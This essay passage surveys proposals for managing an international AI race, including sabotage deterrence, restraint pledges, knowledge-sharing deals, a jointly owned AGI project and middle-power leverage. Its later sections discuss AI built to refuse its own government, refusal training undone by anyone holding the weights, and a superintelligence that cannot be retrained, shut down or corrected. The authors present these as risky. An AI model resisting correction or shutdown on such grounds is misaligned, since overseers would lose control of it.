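Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to prevent any winner without a formal agreement. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to gain sole dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, beginning with covert interference in training and ending, if necessary, with attacks on data centres. States would have no reason to try because they would expect to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the great powers, since each can sabotage the others' projects without anyone's approval.

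The threat of sabotage works only if a state can notice a dangerous project in time, know what conduct calls for a response, and set the project back by a useful amount without starting a war, and critics doubt each of these steps.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), contrast Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but governments see little of a rival's progress in AI and cannot be confident that sabotage would stop it. David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that the proposal must change to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Deterrence can work by denial, which makes an action fail, or by punishment, which makes the consequences outweigh the gains. MAIM relies mainly on denial, so doubts about whether sabotage works weaken it more than they would weaken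 a threat of punishment.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates objections he first made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. Because no obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

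Supporters can answer some of these objections. A saboteur might not need to hit hundreds of targets if the largest training runs depended on a few enormous sites, such as Colossus 2. Spies already follow rivals' technology closely. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a threshold of AI research done by AI with no human involvement. They suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

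The proposed threshold is the weakest of these answers. AI is taking over research gradually, and a laboratory could go from mostly to fully automated without outsiders seeing any change. A government that waited for certainty would probably act too late, but acting on suspicion would lead it to attack harmless projects.

Sabotage also has to be repeated, because a damaged project can start again. Suppose each act has a 5% chance of setting off a war. If each act delays a rival by two years, a decade of delay takes five acts, with a 23% risk of war. If each act gains only six months, a decade takes 20 acts, and the risk is 64%. A threat effective enough that rivals never test it would avoid this risk, but they are likely to test one whose effects are doubtful.

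Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that AI projects would also need security good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage them. Each government would have a strong reason to improve its security to protect its own project. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under such a regime and low under a halt, though they favour a halt themselves.

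Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the regime can restrain leaders only if they believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would make it temporary. They also consider whether a long standoff might produce more dangerous AI. To stay competitive, each state would want systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power.

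Mazarr would replace MAIM's threat of attack with a Resilient Equilibrium. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay roughly level and make their societies harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and over many steps, so neither country could gain complete dominance at any single moment. If he is right, his plan is much safer than MAIM. But if progress is sudden, a laggard that kept its promise not to attack would have no way to stop a leader that broke away. Hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, as he advises, would also make it harder for inspectors to verify any later halt.

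A halt also needs a threat behind it. In a scenario from MIRI's post, a country refuses monitoring, and other governments warn that they will do almost anything to stop it from building ASI, including destroying its AI infrastructure. The post calls this "verification at gunpoint". Such a threat could start the same war as MAIM, and no law would make a nuclear-armed target less likely to retaliate. But parties to a treaty would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation, and they could send inspectors to check a suspicion before anyone acted on it.

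## Agreements meant to make a winner tolerable

A halt and an enforced tie both require the leader to give up winning. If the leader refuses, its rivals can still seek protection from what it might do after it wins. An agreement of this kind faces the same three tests, but two of them, surviving a shift in power and catching cheating in time, are harder to pass than in an arms treaty, because a state that has lost may see a violation clearly and be unable to respond.

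### A promise not to trample

Patell and Guest define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would decide not to trample its adversaries even if AI made it easy, and would try to convince them of this in advance. They argue that restraint serves American interests, because a frightened adversary might start a war that would also be terrible for the United States. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

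The promise has to overcome two problems. The United States might behave differently once it was dominant (the power shift problem) or under a later government (the type shift problem). In Patell and Guest's model, an adversary attacks if the probability of trampling, multiplied by the harm trampling would do, exceeds the harm a war would do. If trampling would be five times as bad as the war, the adversary tolerates a risk of trampling of up to 20%.

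An adversary that is unsure the United States would become dominant needs less reassurance. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so. It then sees a 30% chance of American dominance, and holds back unless it thinks a dominant United States would be more than 67% likely to trample it. If it were certain of American dominance, that limit would fall to 20%. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint could work in realistic conditions, but would probably not fully reassure an adversary that was sure the United States would be both dominant and hostile. The promise also doesn't need to last forever if the adversary expects to catch up.

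### Promises that cost something

Anyone can promise restraint, so an adversary will look for signals that require some sacrifice. Patell and Guest take four kinds of these signals from international relations research, which has mostly studied how states make threats believable.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
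| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its word | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit |

Sunk costs and instalment costs fail as signals of restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and dominating its adversary would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. It would therefore match any payment a restrained government would make, so the adversary could not tell which kind it faced.

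Tying hands and reducible costs can work, because the state loses only if it breaks its promise. If that loss is at least 50 in this example, even an aggressive government would keep its word, so the adversary would not need to know which kind of government it faced. But Patell and Guest doubt that a dominant state would lose that much from a damaged reputation, since it would no longer depend on other countries' cooperation. A deposit has a similar weakness, because if AI made the economy a hundred times larger, a sum that looked enormous when the United States paid it would look trivial when the country was deciding whether to cheat.

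### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty. Even if officials could get around the rule, it would show what the government intended. The government could also limit access to models without the rule and audit how they are used.

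Other measures would make the American government more predictable. It could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, and stop using the special status that lets the Pentagon hide its most secret weapons programmes from all but a few people in Congress. Regular diplomacy would give adversaries fresh evidence each time the government changed.

Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. The Trump administration bombed Iran in 2025 on the view that it did not need congressional approval. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so a new law would need a broader definition. It would also have to cover secret operations, which a president can sometimes disclose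 to only eight congressional leaders.

These measures would demand little of the United States, so it might prefer them to the risk of war. They could also backfire, since special rules for AI weapons would suggest that Washington expected to have such weapons soon. After an American victory, only American institutions could enforce the measures. Foreign governments could see whether Congress had voted, but not whether a secret programme had followed the rules, and they could do nothing about a violation.

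### Removing the option

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible. American AI could be built without the abilities that trampling requires, such as designing decisive weapons, or trained to refuse to use them even when the government asked. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also cheaply undo its refusal training.

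An adversary would have to check every advanced American system and confirm that no others existed, which might mean tracking computing power across the whole country. Even that would not be enough, because harmless-looking research by an approved AI could produce technology that people then turned into weapons. Each AI would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this refusal would make AI harder to correct, which is dangerous if its developers have made a mistake.

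Special chips might enforce some limits automatically. This matters because, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement based only on verification could become unstable and dangerous if states thought a rival might suddenly abandon it. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the chips might take several years to develop, and the technology would not stop a winner from later making chips without the limits.

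They label three further ideas speculative:

- **Escrow.** A third party would hold American assets and keep or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Computer chips suit this best, because the United States could keep them in a country it did not control and still use them remotely. A dominant United States might seize them back, but it would have to strike the host country and its adversary at the same time.
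- **Active shields.** These weapons would fire only in response to an attack. Sensors that judge who attacked first would be easy to argue about and perhaps to fool. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace, since it only has to know where it is. Such weapons would have to make up most of the American arsenal.
- **Automatic degradation.** An American first strike would trigger a penalty, such as cutting the power to military data centres. The 2015 Iran deal had a partly automatic penalty, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

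Escrow is the easiest of these to check after a victory, because the host country would physically hold the chips. The penalty would still have to outweigh the gains from dominance, and the host would have to dare to impose it. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today. The likely winner therefore has the least reason to accept the measures that would best protect a loser.

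### Paying a laggard with knowledge

The leader could also give the laggard something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, compares offering money with offering knowledge. In its model, two states add to their AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Research has a cost, and in each period it may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery by the leading state has a small chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. After that, the winner gains and the loser loses in every period.

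Under the knowledge-sharing deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. The leader is sure to win, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

Paying a laggard to stop its research can fail because the laggard falls further behind while it waits. Suppose that by year five the laggard will be too far behind to compete, so the leader will stop paying. The laggard should then start racing again in year four, while it still has a chance. A leader that expects this will not pay in year four, so the laggard should return to the race in year three. The same reasoning applies back to the first year, so the deal never starts. A single large payment fails too, because the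 laggard can take the money and keep racing.

Shared knowledge avoids this because it always keeps the laggard close enough to race. It works better than money when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far away. In other cases either works, and in some only money does.

### Why the gap must be the right size

In one of the draft's examples, a state loses four times as much by losing the race as it gains by winning. The two states can agree only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind, where it would have about a 24% chance of winning an open race. If it is one behind, its chance is about 35%, which is too much to give up, so it prefers to race. If it is three behind, its chance is about 17%. At that distance or more, the leader prefers to race because the laggard is too weak for the leader to keep making concessions.

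High stakes make this deal easier to reach, even though they made a disaster more likely in the race models. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, the laggard in the example accepts the deal however far behind it is, but the leader always refuses because it no longer fears a race enough. A laggard that is far behind gives up without payment if the returns from ordinary AI are low, and the two sides reach no deal at any gap if those returns are very high.

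The deal can survive some cheating, though agreements are possible in fewer cases when one side can hide its research. In one version, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. The draft does not test what happens when neither side can see what the other is doing.

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the model some support. An early American and Soviet draft banned the spread of nuclear weapons and offered little in return. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence had thought could build a bomb within a decade. The final 1968 text included a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology. However, the historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was a trade of this kind, since the United States also shared technology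 with countries that stayed outside it. Other studies suggest that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one of them also finds that treaty members are less likely to start a weapons programme.

China's lag of roughly half a year might be the right size for such a deal, although nobody knows how to convert months into the discoveries in the model. But Chinese companies already learn much from American ones without giving up anything in return. Washington would have to stop much of this copying before it had knowledge to trade, and then share that knowledge despite its present policy of holding China back.

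The model ends when the leader wins. The leader keeps the final discovery, neither state can make another move, and the laggard suffers the loss from then on. Knowledge sharing could make the race slower and safer, but a state that feared subordination would therefore need a separate promise about what happened after the race. The model also leaves out war, so it cannot show whether a laggard would attack as transformative AI approached.

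### Sharing the proceeds

States could promise to share the gains from AI after the race. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources for building AI, such as chips and data, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. They argue that a credible promise would make states less likely to race, because losing would harm them less. *Sharing the AI Windfall* makes a strategic case for the United States to share money, or monitored access to its best private models, to win support for international agreements.

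The best-known proposal for sharing money is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. They would make the promise before they had such profits, when it costs them little, but keeping it can become expensive just as it starts to matter. OpenAI began with a similar rule that capped investors' returns and directed anything above the cap to a non-profit organisation. Dennis and colleagues report that the company later planned to drop this structure to attract investors.

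Governments do not have a strong record of sharing wealth either. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in foreign aid, but only five of 31 countries passed that mark in 2023. By contrast, in the *Strategic Preemption* model of two states about to deploy AI, the winner might have to give up almost half of the prize to prevent a dangerous rush. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that present trends could exclude billions of people from AI's benefits.

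How well a gift protects its recipient depends on whether the winner can take it back. A winner can instantly cut off online access to a model, and could stop payments or freeze foreign shareholdings almost as easily. Dennis and colleagues note that a country that had planned around such benefits could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received them. Chips on the recipient's territory and knowledge of how to build AI are much harder to withdraw, but they could also help the recipient catch up, tempt it back into the race or spread dangerous abilities to others.

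A loser would not need inspectors, because it could easily see if payments or access had stopped. But it would need some way to make the winner resume them, and the poorer countries that most need the benefits do not have one.

### A jointly owned winner

Several states could instead build the first powerful AI together, so that no single government controlled it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses as its model Intelsat, an international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead in the technology and could have built the system alone, but according to the paper, it chose to share control mainly to win influence in the Cold War.

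Under Intelsat's interim terms of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. Permanent terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. The American negotiators had accepted that the United States would lose some control later, because everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make a similar concession if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

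Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the design to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and the rest would be for sale.

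The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what rules the AI follows and when the project deploys it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. All the founders together would hold only 67% of the votes, so to pass a major decision the United States would need nearly all the other founders or the support of countries that had bought shares later. But no group could pass a major decision against American wishes.

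The design also has physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project once it has AGI. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have switches that could disable the project's data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of the founders would have to consent to unlock the model.

These safeguards would give the other founders a check after the project succeeded, as long as the United States had no other copy of the AI. Since a model has to be unlocked to do any work, the safeguards would depend on nobody copying it while it was running. Forethought's 2025 study leaves open whether anyone could enforce the commitments once one member had a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* makes the more general point that, after a very fast leap in AI, the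 first project to build AGI could determine what happened next and would give power back only if it chose to.

China would gain much less protection. It could join later and buy shares, but not as a founder. If it stayed outside and followed the rules, it would receive about 0.9% of the shares, assuming every country qualified. Half of the 10% is divided equally and half by population. China would also get access to some of the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it kept training advanced models itself, it would lose AI-related trade.

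A share of 0.9% might still be worth a lot if AI made the world vastly richer, but China could not enforce the promise about sovereignty. To secure a decisive lead, the project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Beijing might see this as similar to the Baruch Plan, under which a rival would also have had to give up its programme while the United States kept the technology. Forethought accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

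Rival states have occasionally built things together. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* includes ITER, a nuclear fusion project whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. Its votes are weighted, and the EU holds 45% of them. But fusion research does not threaten to make one member dominant. The same overview attributes America's refusal to join the International Seabed Authority to that body's lack of weighted voting. An AI project that gave China an equal vote would therefore have trouble attracting the United States.

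### States that cannot win

Most countries, including rich ones such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, have no realistic chance of building the first superintelligence. Forethought calls them middle powers and advises them to use their leverage while the United States still needs their help against China. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies, for example, make chips or equipment that American AI depends on.

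In return, middle powers should demand access to the best AI on the same terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. Access might be enough to keep them prosperous, because AI creates value when combined with factories, skilled workers and established brands, which they already have. Competition between AI companies could also keep prices low. To deter a cut-off, Forethought suggests that middle powers host secure data centres, invest in AI companies and use AI widely. It does not recommend that they build their own frontier models, because catching up would be too hard.

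Forethought's most forceful suggestion is that middle powers should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington denies them access to AI. This threat is weaker than it sounds. It would damage alliances that many of these countries rely on for defence, and China would have no more reason than the United States to honour its promises after winning. The threat would also stop working if the United States learned to make all its own chips or already had enough of them.

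To make a deal last longer, allies could ask for kill switches on American data centres and use them if Washington withdrew access. They would then not need to trust the winner, but the switches would have to cover every important data centre, including any built later. The United States would also have to accept that foreign governments could destroy its most valuable infrastructure, just as it was gaining the power to refuse.

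If middle powers lose their leverage, they would need protection built into the AI itself. Forethought proposes that they demand a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States or China crush them. The winner could still become much richer than everyone else, but it could not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought argues, optimistically, that the United States would give up little by agreeing, because it does not want to conquer its allies. In return, it would get their economic cooperation and a lower risk of attacks on its data centres.

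The AI's refusal would protect other countries only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one without the rule, or destroy the computers it ran on. Forethought says this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which many Americans might consider insane. Inspecting how developers had trained the AI would not be enough for other countries to confirm that the promise was binding. They would have to judge whether the AI would win a struggle against the American government.

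After the win, the AI would enforce the promise, and nobody could correct it if its rules were wrong. A country that demanded such an AI to escape subordination would accept some of the danger of losing control. Forethought expects any handover to happen gradually, with no clear point after which people could no longer take power back.

Middle powers could start with smaller requests whose fulfillment they can check now. Forethought suggests asking to see the rules that govern the powerful models the American government uses, and arguing that military AI should obey international law. It advises them to start early, because they will lose influence as the American lead grows.
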